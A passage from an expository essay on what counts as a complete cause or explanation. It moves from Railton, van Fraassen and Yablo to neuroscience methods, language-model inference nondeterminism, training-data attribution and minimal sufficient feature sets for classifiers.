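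But a deduction can succeed without explaining anything. In a well-known counterexample, someone casts a "dissolving spell" on a sample of table salt and drops it into water. All table salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this sample will dissolve. The spell is irrelevant, because salt dissolves just as well without it. Hobbes's definition would exclude the spell, since it includes only what is necessary for the effect, but a deduction can contain any number of premises that are irrelevant to the effect.

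The model is also hard to satisfy. "The wiring shorted" contains no law, and nobody can deduce a fire from it. One defence is that such a remark explains by pointing to a full argument that the speaker may be unable to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* calls this the "hidden structure strategy".

### The ideal text

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, turned this defence into a theory and extended it to chance events. He calls the full account of an event its *ideal text*. One of his examples is a nucleus of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle during a period of length τ. By law, any such nucleus that outside radiation does not disturb has a probability of

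1 − e^(−λτ)

of doing so, where λ is a constant for that kind of nucleus. These nuclei last about 6.5 billion years on average, so for a period of one year the probability is about one in 6.5 billion. The ideal text derives the law from quantum mechanics, states that this nucleus was undisturbed uranium-238, concludes that it had that probability of decaying, and adds that it did decay. Railton counts this as a full explanation of the decay, however improbable the decay was. Papineau would count it only as an explanation of the probability.

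Scientists rarely write out anything like an ideal text, so Railton places actual explanations on a continuum, according to how much of the text a person could reconstruct from them. "The Geiger counter is clicking because the rock beside it contains uranium" supplies one central feature of the text. "The muon decayed because it was unstable" supplies less, though it rules out that something knocked the particle apart. A textbook derivation supplies far more. A statement fails to explain only if it gives no help in reconstructing the text.

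David Lewis took the less demanding view that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, and that this information need not include a law. On this view, a fire officer who tells the owner only that nobody started the fire deliberately has explained it a little, because that is information about the fire's causal history.

Both views account for how the fire experts could explain the fire without knowing its complete cause. Both also seem to imply that adding any other part of the cause would have improved the experts' explanation.

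### Why this rather than that

Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), treated an explanation as an answer to a question of the form "Why this rather than that?" People usually leave the second half unspoken. Someone who asks why the house burned may want to know any of the following:

- why it burned that evening rather than the evening before;
- why the fire started in that wall rather than behind the brick fireplace, where the same wire also ran;
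- why the house burned down rather than suffering a scorched ceiling.

The short circuit answers the first question but not the second, because we may suppose the current was just as dangerous behind the brick. The dry timber answers the second, and the missing sprinkler helps with the third. The oxygen answers none of them, since it was there on both evenings and in both places. All of these conditions belong to the same complete cause, so reciting all of it in answer to the first question would include the right answer without showing which condition it was.

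If the questioner's interests alone determined what counts as an explanation, however, any fact could explain any other. If an astrologer asked for an answer in terms of the planets, the position of Mars would explain the fire. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, report a similar objection from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. He argued that a purely pragmatic account, which defines explanation entirely by the interests and context of the people involved, has no room for objective relations of relevance. He suggested that Railton's ideal text could help supply them.

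The two ideas fit together because the questioner chooses the contrast, and facts about the house then determine what made the difference. If she asks about this evening rather than last evening, the difference is the wiring, which had changed, and not the oxygen, which had not.

When an outcome is a matter of chance, some contrasts cannot be explained. Railton describes a weedkiller that cuts a milkweed plant's probability of surviving the next 24 hours from 0.9999 to 0.05. One plant gets a full dose and survives. He thinks the spraying belongs in the explanation of its survival, although it made survival much less likely, because it put the plant in the state from which it went on to survive. As with the two patients who received the same dose of a drug, we can explain why the plant's chance was 0.05 rather than 0.9999, but not why it survived rather than died. Railton thinks an explanation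 should not try to show why it survived rather than died, because if there were a reason, the process would not be a matter of chance.

### The pigeon and the scarlet chip

A questioner can fix the contrast and still receive too much detail, even within a single condition. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and at nothing else. Someone shows her a chip that happens to be scarlet, and she pecks it. We could say that she pecked because it was scarlet, because it was red, or because it was coloured:

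| Property | Would she peck at every chip that has it? | Would she peck at any chip that lacks it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Yes | Yes, a crimson one |
| Red | Yes | No |
| Coloured | No, not a blue one | No |

Only "red" is both enough for the pecking and required for it. Yablo calls a cause *proportional* to its effect when it meets both requirements. These requirements resemble Hobbes's two clauses, but they govern how specific each condition is as well as which conditions belong on the list. We cannot get from "scarlet" to "red" by deleting a condition, because the chip's colour is one condition however exactly we describe it.

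"The chip was scarlet" is true and more detailed than "the chip was red". But a listener told that the pigeon pecked because the chip was scarlet will expect her to ignore a crimson one. She would peck at that too, because her pecking depended on the chip being red, whatever the shade, and the extra detail obscures this.

"Red" is also preferable for a logical reason. The generalisation "if a chip is red, she pecks" implies "if a chip is scarlet, she pecks", but not the other way round. The generalisation about red therefore tells us more about the pigeon's behaviour, even though it describes the chip in less detail. So an explanation can become more informative as its description of the cause becomes less detailed. Railton can accept this, because his scale measures information about a text that includes laws, and a law about red gives more information about such a text than a law about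 scarlet.

Proportionality needs a limit, however. Suppose the same pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles her chin. She would then peck at a blue chip while being tickled, so the chip doesn't have to be red for her to peck. The only proportional cause would be "the chip was red or someone tickled her", which nobody would offer as the reason she pecked at this chip. One reply is that nobody tickled her, and we were asking why she pecked at this chip rather than at others. This seems right, but it means that we must settle which alternatives to consider before we can judge how specific a cause should be. Mackie's causal field also specifies which alternatives to consider.

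The file of particle positions from the first section is too specific, as "scarlet" was, but in far more details. It includes the faulty wire, but also the exact position of every carbon atom in the timber, and almost any other arrangement would have burned too. A homeowner with unlimited computing power could discover this by changing entries in the file and calculating the results. But she would be learning from the changes, and she could not tell from the file alone which ones to try.

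### All the relevant details

Many sciences explain by describing a *mechanism*, a set of parts whose organised interactions produce what is being explained. Critics have accused philosophers who emphasise mechanisms of believing that adding detail always improves a model. Carl Craver and David Kaplan replied in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). On their account, a complete explanation contains all the *relevant* details, where relevance depends on a stated contrast. Adding relevant details improves an explanation, other things being equal, and adding irrelevant ones does not.

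According to the philosopher James Woodward's test of relevance, one factor is relevant to another if, roughly, the second would change under an ideal intervention on the first, meaning one that affects other things only by changing the first. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, apply the test to a balloon that pops while someone is heating it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature. We can use it to work out how the volume would have differed at another temperature, so the heating explains the pop. Salmon denied that the law explains such events, because it leaves out the gas molecules that cause them. But the balloon would have popped whichever way each molecule had been moving, as long as the gas was that hot.

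The molecules become relevant if Anna asks why gases at least approximately obey this law. She is then asking for an explanation of the law itself, and Siegel and Craver point out that we cannot explain something merely by redescribing it. An answer has to include at least some of what happens inside the gas. The same detail can therefore be unnecessary in one explanation and essential in another, even though both concern the same balloon.

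Details about individual parts can also be irrelevant when the effect depends on how the parts are connected. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, discuss a classic result by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz about epidemics. In a ring of 1,000 people who each meet only the five nearest people on either side, an infection needs 100 steps to reach the person directly opposite. If two people on opposite sides also meet, the infection can cross in a single step. Watts and Strogatz found that a few such long-range contacts are enough to make a disease spread quickly through a population otherwise made up of tight local groups.

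The short average distance between people explains why the epidemic spread in days rather than months. A list of every handshake would not improve that explanation, though it would help explain why one particular person caught the disease and her neighbour did not. Krickel and colleagues conclude that explanations of the first kind can be complete without such detail.

The relevant details alone may be too many to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver acknowledges that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists omit details for legitimate practical reasons. A complete explanation can still be an ideal even if people should usually leave details out. Similarly, a surveyor's complete map of a city can be the standard for judging whether a tourist map is accurate, although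 no tourist would want to carry the surveyor's map.

### Which details are relevant?

A scientist can follow the rule "include all the relevant details" only if she can tell which details are relevant. Craver and Glennan (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, write that parts are relevant to a phenomenon when they belong to the mechanism responsible for it. This may be true, but it does not help a scientist who has not yet found the mechanism, because she would already need to know the explanation to know what to include in it.

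Woodward's test avoids the circle because an experimenter can apply it to one part at a time. She can interfere with a part and see whether the phenomenon changes without knowing how the rest of the mechanism works. In Craver's approach, she also starts the phenomenon and checks whether the part responds. When someone solves a maze, for example, activity changes in certain regions of the brain, and damage to those regions makes mazes harder to solve.

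She still has to choose the phenomenon and its contrast before the first experiment. If she treats "solving mazes" as one ability when the subject combines several, her results will mix the parts involved in each. She also has to divide the system into parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a system has one correct division. A biologist can find mechanisms in an organ, a cell or an ion channel. They argue that the level that matters most depends largely on what the researchers want to do. They also hold that researchers need careful studies of a system's behaviour to identify what requires explaining, and cannot learn everything by looking inside.

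So experimenters can only partly determine in advance which details are relevant. They begin with a guess about what the system does and what its parts are, run tests, and revise the guess when the results make no sense. This is an ordinary way to do science, but it means they can use "include all the relevant details" to judge a finished explanation, not to find one.

### A chip with nothing hidden

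Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this kind of experiment on a system whose correct explanation was already known. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, were connected. With this wiring diagram, Jonas and Kording could simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The simulated chip was deterministic and they could alter any part of it, so they had data and control that neuroscientists don't have for a brain.

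Electrical engineers explain such a processor by its organisation. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers held in two small stores called *registers*. The circuit that adds consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. The upper levels of this explanation leave out individual transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead to a similar explanation.

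They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of the chip. Then they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others. Removing some of these stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might mistakenly conclude that it had a transistor specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

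Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because no transistor on the chip is specific to a game. Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding, that one game happens to need while starting up and another does not. A fourth game would probably give a different pattern.

The experiment's results were not false, however. *Donkey Kong* does not start when that transistor is removed from that chip, so the transistor is necessary there, but it does not follow that its job is to run *Donkey Kong*. The 1,565 removals with no effect are also easy to misread. A transistor might be idle during these three games, or another part might make up for its loss, as when all three switches of the voting device are on. Looking for back-ups by removing two transistors at a time would take about 6.2 million runs for each game.

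Other methods did little better. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although none was directly involved in setting that brightness. They also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict later activity in another. This test correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which stores results, but for *Pitfall* it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

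The study is strong evidence that a complete record need not yield an explanation, since the researchers had such a record and did not get an explanation from it. It is weaker evidence against Railton, whose ideal text would include the theory of how such a machine works. A defender of completeness can say that the researchers had a complete log of voltages but lacked that theory, which a complete explanation also needs.

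### "Necessary and sufficient" circuits

Neuroscientists can now switch chosen groups of neurons off and on in living animals. If a fly stops grooming when an experimenter silences a group, and starts when she activates it, she may report that the neurons are "necessary and sufficient" for grooming. In *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior* (2017), the neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin argued that saying such a circuit explains the behaviour is at best misleading, because it treats evidence that the behaviour depends on the circuit as an understanding of how the brain produces the behaviour.

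Calling the neurons "necessary" and "sufficient" overstates what the experiments show. Silencing them shows that they are needed under the conditions tested, but the fly might groom by another route under other conditions. Activating them shows only that they are enough in a living fly with working legs and an otherwise intact nervous system. In Mackie's terms, they are at most part of a sufficient set of conditions.

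The wall switch for Rothman's lamp passes both tests, since turning it off puts the lamp out and turning it on lights it. Someone could know this without knowing how electricity makes a bulb shine. She could still explain why the lamp is on rather than off, which is often what people want to know. Similarly, a doctor who can stop a seizure by silencing certain neurons has learned something valuable, even if she can't say what those neurons compute. Gomez-Marin's criticism therefore applies to neuroscientists who present such a result as an account of how the behaviour works, but not to those who present it only as a finding about what the behaviour depends on.

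### Were the methods to blame?

Someone who still hopes for a causal explanation of the brain can reply that the processor study shows only that the methods were poor. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They suggest that they would have learned more from the removals if they could have isolated one function, perhaps by making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. They recorded only the start of each game, so they did not observe much of what the chip can do, and some of their analyses could detect only simple, linear relationships. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene activity in single cells, also takes the study as a call for new approaches and says that its own field may be in a similar position.

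This reply is largely convincing. Engineers do understand the chip, so the goal is achievable for at least one complex system. But the improved experiment requires knowledge the original lacked. To make the chip repeat an addition, a researcher must already suspect that it adds. Jonas and Kording say that someone might be able to find an adder if they had a strong understanding of how the chip represents numbers and could separately control the inputs and outputs of one region.

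The same holds for deciding how much detail to put into a model of the brain. *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (Miłkowski, 2016) argues that such models should contain only causally relevant detail, which can be judged only in relation to a particular phenomenon to explain. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (Papo and Buldú, 2025) lists many features that standard network models of the brain omit, including differences between types of neuron, signal delays, and the glial cells that support and regulate neurons. Papo and Buldú do not recommend adding all of these features. They think that finding the right level of detail will require understanding how a given network structure can perform specific functions.

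Jonas and Kording propose that neuroscientists test their methods on processors, where they can check the answers. We have little reason to trust a method on a brain if it cannot find the registers in the 6502, a chip of 3,510 transistors. Success on the chip would be less conclusive than failure, because a small team designed the 6502 out of separate modules and nobody designed the brain. Nobody designed the inner workings of an artificial neural network either, so researchers who remove its parts to learn what they do have no engineer's diagram to check their answers against.

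## The complete cause of one language-model output

A single run of a language model is probably the best candidate for an event whose complete cause a person could write down. Engineers know the rule for every step, they can store the numbers that go in, and the computer is a shielded system. But the list of conditions is longer than most chatbot users would expect, and it includes other users' actions.

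### The conditions of a run

Suppose a customer asks a shop's language model about a refund. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a similar case to separate the reasons why the same request can lead to different results. The model writes its reply one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network scores every token in its vocabulary, a program called the *decoder* picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Six kinds of condition together determine the reply.

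The list starts with the exact stored values of the weights, because companies often store weights with fewer digits to save memory. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) compared several sources of small differences in a model's numbers and found that this choice of number format had the largest effect.

The second condition is the full input text. Besides the customer's message, it can include the shop's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, documents the system has fetched, and the result of looking up the order. If someone updates the order database between two runs, the model receives a different input even though the customer typed the same words.

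The next part of the cause is the decoding rule, the rule for choosing each token from the network's scores. *Sampling* means picking the next token at random, with chances that depend on those scores. Raising the *temperature* setting makes the chances more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the top-scoring token. In Hydari and Iqbal's invented example, the system can look up the order, pass the case to a human, ask a question or refuse, with chances of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2% at temperature 1. The chance of looking up the order rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, decoders usually take the top-scoring token. Users cannot always control the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes documentation in which the developer DeepSeek states that setting a temperature for its reasoning model causes no error and has no effect.

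If the decoder samples, the random numbers it uses are a fourth condition. The decoder in effect lays the four chances end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a number. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.50 lands in the first stretch, so the system looks up the order, while a draw of 0.70 lands in the second, so it sends the case to a human. The draws come from a *pseudo-random generator*, a program that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence that looks random but is always the same for that seed. Hobbes's view of dice is correct here, because the 20% chance describes what an onlooker doesn't know.

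The fifth condition is the software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a change its engineers made in August 2025 to how its Claude models select tokens. The change exposed a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. As a result, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether this error occurred depended on which operations ran before or after the shortcut and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so an engineer who used those tools to investigate the error could change the conditions that caused it.

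The last condition is the order in which the hardware does its arithmetic.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store a network's numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a limited number of leading digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1008, which rounds to 1010. Neither result is exact, and they differ only because of the order of addition.

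Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study that the AI company published in September 2025, gives this example from ordinary computer arithmetic:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In another test, a short program shuffled eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them up, and repeated this 10,000 times. It produced 102 different totals.

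Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that work at the same time. The programs that run these models mostly avoid having cores add their results to a total as they finish, in an unpredictable order. Such adding was a common explanation for varying answers, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU can multiply the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times and get exactly the same result each time.

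The order depends instead on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, servers process requests from different users together in a *batch*. Each core can compute whole sums when there are many requests, but some cores would be idle when there are few, so the program may split one sum among several cores and then combine the parts. In the three-digit example, a single core working from left to right gets 1000. If one core holds the 1000 and another adds the two 4s, the combined result is 1010. The reply a user receives can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

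### The same question a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with a version of Qwen3, an openly available model with 235 billion weights. They gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. Although the decoder was not sampling, the model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

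All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Differences in rounding are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. But each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so once two runs choose different tokens, their inputs differ too.

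In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern when they sent 350 requests to a smaller model, first one at a time and then under load. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the relevant parts of the program with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property they call *batch invariance*. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is good evidence that batch size was the missing condition. The batch-invariant program was slower in a separate test with a smaller model. It took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, after some work to speed it up, while the standard program took 26 seconds.

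Work in 2026 has reduced this slowdown. Gond and colleagues found that in one existing system, a single request that needed a repeatable answer could cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. Their system generates text the fast way, recomputes it in a fixed order, and redoes any part that does not match. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast methods of adding but stops the program from choosing among them by batch size. On two large models, this took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. Xin, Feng and colleagues also found that under the standard settings, changing only the server load altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

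Rounding can also change the output at temperatures above zero. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that rounding shifts a token's probability most when that probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9. In the refund example, such a shift moves the boundaries between the tokens' stretches of the line, so the same recorded draw may pick a different token.

In Cankaya's experiments, a reply depended on how many other users there were, not on what they wrote. But *DiFR* (2025) describes a possible exception in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. If a sub-network can process only a limited number of tokens at once, the text of one request can affect which sub-networks process another. A complete record of what caused one user's reply might then have to include other users' messages, which a company may have good reasons not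 to keep. Anthropic reports that its privacy controls made its bugs harder to reproduce.

Races between cores also still occur. Cankaya found them in some programs that handle compressed weights. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that an exact repeat of one computation matched at only 30% of positions until the researchers disabled a routine in one software library. Which core finishes first can depend on conditions such as the chip's temperature and delays in its memory. A follower of Hobbes can say that the result still had a complete cause, but nobody records these conditions.

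Without races, the list can be short enough to use. Cankaya fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the weight format, the division of work among chips and the batch size, and got bit-for-bit identical results, even on different physical copies of the same GPU. Cankaya also wrote a program for an ordinary processor that predicts every bit of the results from several types of GPU. Most tests covered single blocks of a small network, but one covered a full pass through it. The prediction required stating every condition that made a difference, so it is stronger evidence than a repeat on the same machine, which could succeed because of a condition nobody had noticed.

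### What a replay gives

If engineers record all the conditions of a run, they can replay it exactly and study a rare failure repeatedly without waiting for it to happen again. They can also change one condition to test whether it mattered. Suppose the shop's model passed a simple refund request to a human, and an engineer suspects one sentence in the standing instructions. She deletes it, keeps everything else the same, and runs the model again. If the model now looks up the order, the sentence made the difference in that run. Without an exact replay, a different random draw or a busier server might have caused the change.

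Even when the random numbers are kept the same, an edit can change which token is picked because of how the tokens are arranged on the line from 0 to 1. Suppose four tokens have chances of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. The second token's stretch runs from 0.20 to 0.50, so a draw of 0.45 picks it. After the engineer's edit, the chances are 10%, 33%, 30% and 27%. The second token's stretch now runs from 0.10 to 0.43, so the same draw picks the third token, although the edit made the second token more likely and left the third token's chance unchanged.

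*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) avoids this with a different way of sampling. The decoder gives each token its own random number, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. If someone reuses the random numbers after a change, the original token can be replaced only by one whose probability has risen relative to its own. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same method to infer random numbers that could have produced an existing text, then uses them to generate what an altered model would have written. This way of sampling and the previous one give the same overall statistics, but their results can differ on what would have happened in a particular run. So to say what the model would have written, an engineer needs to know how the decoder uses its random numbers as well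 as how likely each token was.

As with the file of particle positions, the engineer cannot tell from a replay alone which conditions mattered, and a thousand replays give no more information than one. She has to choose which conditions to change. If two sentences in the instructions were each enough to send the case to a human, deleting only one makes no difference, as with the three switches. She also can't tell from replaying a single input whether the model will treat the next customer's refund the same way, or even the same request with a spelling mistake.

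### The causes of the weights

The record of a run does not cover what caused the weights. Someone who asks why a model writes that Feynman was born in Queens may want to know which documents it learned this from.

A model's final weights depend on the random weights it starts from, the training data and its order, the software, and the order of arithmetic operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers used batch-invariant and repeatable arithmetic in training and running the model, with what they describe as minimal loss of speed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that once researchers fix the initial weights and the data order, the model's output varies only with the data.

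*Training-data attribution* estimates how a model's output would change if some training examples were missing. The direct method is to remove the examples, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but retraining a large model for every question would take far too much computation. Finding the most influential group of examples is harder still, because there are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten documents from a million.

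Most methods therefore estimate the answer without retraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes several families of methods. Some approximate how the trained model would respond if an example counted slightly less, and others follow the course of training. A third kind retrains on random subsets of the data and uses the results to predict the effects of other removals.

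The first kind gives every example a weight of 1. Let *f* be a measure of the output, such as the model's error on the Feynman question, and let *g* be the rate at which *f* changes as we increase one example's weight. Removing the example means lowering its weight to 0, so the estimated change in *f* is −*g*. If lowering an example's weight by 1% raises the error by 0.002, the method predicts that removing the example would raise the error by 0.2. For a group of examples, we add up the separate estimates.

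*MAGIC* (2025) calculates these rates exactly by working backward through every step of the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one such calculation can predict the effect of removing any group of examples. But the predictions cover only one question about the model, and each further question needs its own calculation. *MathaMAGICal* reports that a quantity the method carries through training can grow too large for the computer to store over a full run.

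Even an exact rate gives only a straight-line estimate, which can fail when examples overlap. Suppose two documents both state that Feynman was born in Queens, and either would be enough for the model to learn it. Removing one changes little, so each may get a low score, and their sum is also low. Yet removing both could change the answer. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that many practical methods add up individual scores to avoid the computation needed to search through groups of examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that redundancy among examples makes attribution less accurate.

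### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers can test these estimates by carrying out some of the removals. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes a standard test. The researchers draw 100 random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and measure its error on a set of test examples. They then score how well the attribution method predicted the order of the 100 models' errors, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. The test takes a lot of computation because it requires 100 rounds of training, and the models in this study had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, far fewer than the model in the Feynman experiment. The test also checks only the order of the effects, so a method that predicted every effect at half its true size could still get a perfect score.

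*DATE-LM* (2025) uses a more direct check. It planted false facts in the training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada, and used each method to find the examples responsible. It then removed the ten top-ranked examples for each subject, retrained the model, and counted how often the model still gave the false answer. The model gave false answers less often when attribution methods had chosen the examples than when simpler methods had. The test is convincing because the right answer is known, but a planted error is probably easier to trace than a true fact that thousands of documents repeat.

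*MAGIC* claims much higher accuracy, predicting the effect of changing the data almost exactly by standard measures. This is partly because it answers a narrower question. Conventional methods predict what would happen on average if someone trained a new model from new random initial values without the example. *MAGIC* keeps the initial values and data order fixed and predicts how this particular model would have turned out. That prediction suits someone investigating a particular model's answer, but a company deciding whether to leave a document out of its next training run needs the average.

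Both questions are about whether examples were needed, or how much they contributed, not about what was sufficient. Suppose removing ten documents stops a model from writing that Feynman was born in Queens. A model trained on those ten documents alone could hardly write a sentence, because it would have learned almost no English.

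## Which inputs suffice for a classifier's decision

A few features of an input can be sufficient for a trained network's decision. A *classifier* is a program that sorts each input into one of several classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". The input consists of *features*, such as the answers on a form or the pixels of an image. A *sufficient feature set* is a set of features whose actual values fix the decision, whatever values the other features take. The full set of features is always sufficient, so researchers look for sets that are minimal in Mackie's sense. Researchers call these minimal sets "sufficient reasons" or "abductive explanations".

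### A lender's decision

Suppose a lender's classifier approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and no past default, or if she has a guarantor. One applicant has all three. Her guarantor is a sufficient set alone, because the lender would approve her with any income and any record. Her high income and clean record are another, because with both of them she doesn't need a guarantor. Neither of those two is enough without the other, so her minimal sets are

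- {guarantor}
- {high income, no past default}.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines the *complete reason* for a decision as all its minimal sets joined by "or". For this applicant it is "a guarantor, or a high income and no past default". It has the same form as Mackie's formula for the house fire, but includes only sets of features she actually has. For someone with a guarantor, no past default and a low income, the complete reason is just "a guarantor".

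By Darwiche and Hirth's definition, a feature is needed if it belongs to every minimal set. Changing a needed feature alone always changes the decision. Our applicant has no needed feature, since the lender would still have approved her if she had lost any one of the three. Now suppose the lender refuses a man with a low income, a past default and no guarantor. The minimal sets for his refusal are {no guarantor, low income} and {no guarantor, past default}. "No guarantor" is in both, so he could reverse the decision by finding a guarantor, but not by earning more.

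The complete reason for a decision about one person can also reveal how the classifier treats other people. In an example from Darwiche and Hirth, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and also have high grades, work experience, an earlier application or a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam and has high grades and a rich hometown. One of her minimal sets is {passed the exam, rich hometown}. Because the set is minimal, passing the exam is not enough alone, so the college must refuse some applicants who passed it. None of them come from a rich town, and the college would admit any of them if they did. The classifier is therefore biased, although it would have admitted Susan from any town.

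As with the device of 21 switches, a short rule can replace a long list of minimal sets. Suppose a lender has ten requirements and accepts either of two documents as proof of each. An applicant who sends all twenty documents has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets, but the complete reason is "at least one document from each pair". According to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a program can compute the complete reason quickly if the classifier is in a suitable logical form. Researchers have translated some types of neural network into logical circuits. For other types, they usually look for a single minimal set.

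### Finding a minimal set by deletion

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the usual algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any allowed value, and keep all previously freed features free.
3. Ask a *verifier*, a program that proves facts about the classifier, whether the decision can now change.
4. If it can, fix the feature again. If it can't, leave the feature free.
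5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other features.

For the approved applicant, suppose the algorithm considers income first, then past default, then the guarantor. It can free income and past default because having a guarantor is enough for approval. It must keep the guarantor fixed, so it returns {guarantor}. If it starts with the guarantor instead, it can free that input but must keep the other two fixed, so it returns {high income, no past default}. Both sets are minimal, but {guarantor} is the smallest.

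The algorithm needs only one pass through the features, because freeing more features can only give the decision more ways to change. A feature it had to fix again early in the pass would still have to be fixed at the end.

The algorithm has to keep earlier features free while it tests later ones. As Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*, two features can each be irrelevant when tested separately but matter jointly. The lender would still approve our applicant if only her income changed, or if she only lost her guarantor, but it would refuse her if she had both a low income and no guarantor. Testing the three switches one at a time leads to the same mistake.

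Because the order affects the result, programs try to free the least important features first. Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, since the explanation is supposed to reveal which features matter. A rough estimate of importance can still help. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) estimate for each pixel how far the winning class's lead could shrink if only that pixel varied, and start with the pixels that have the smallest estimates.

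### What the verifier has to prove

The verifier has to show that no values of the free features change the decision. In the lender example, the verifier can try all eight combinations of the three features. But there are about 5 × 10²¹⁰ ways to fill in 700 free pixels of a black-and-white image, so the verifier needs a proof that covers all of them at once.

One way to check whether a set of features is sufficient is to compute the range of values each unit in the network can take when only the other features vary. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has three input features, with values 0, 1 and 1. Suppose we fix the second and third features and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One unit adds twice the first feature, twice the second and the third, so its output lies between 3 and 5. Continuing these calculations through the network gives class 1 a score between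 15 and 22 and class 2 a score between 46 and 55. The network therefore always picks class 2, so the second and third features are sufficient. If the two ranges had overlapped, we could not have told whether these two features were sufficient, because the lowest score for class 2 and the highest for class 1 might never occur together.

When the ranges overlap, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which output zero if their sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Treating these as separate cases gives tighter ranges, but each unit split this way can double the number of cases. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Verifiers therefore run with a time limit and can return a proof, a *counterexample* (an input that changes the decision), or no answer.

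Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that checking whether a given set of inputs is sufficient for a neural network's decision is coNP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a false claim of sufficiency, but no known method confirms every true claim in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

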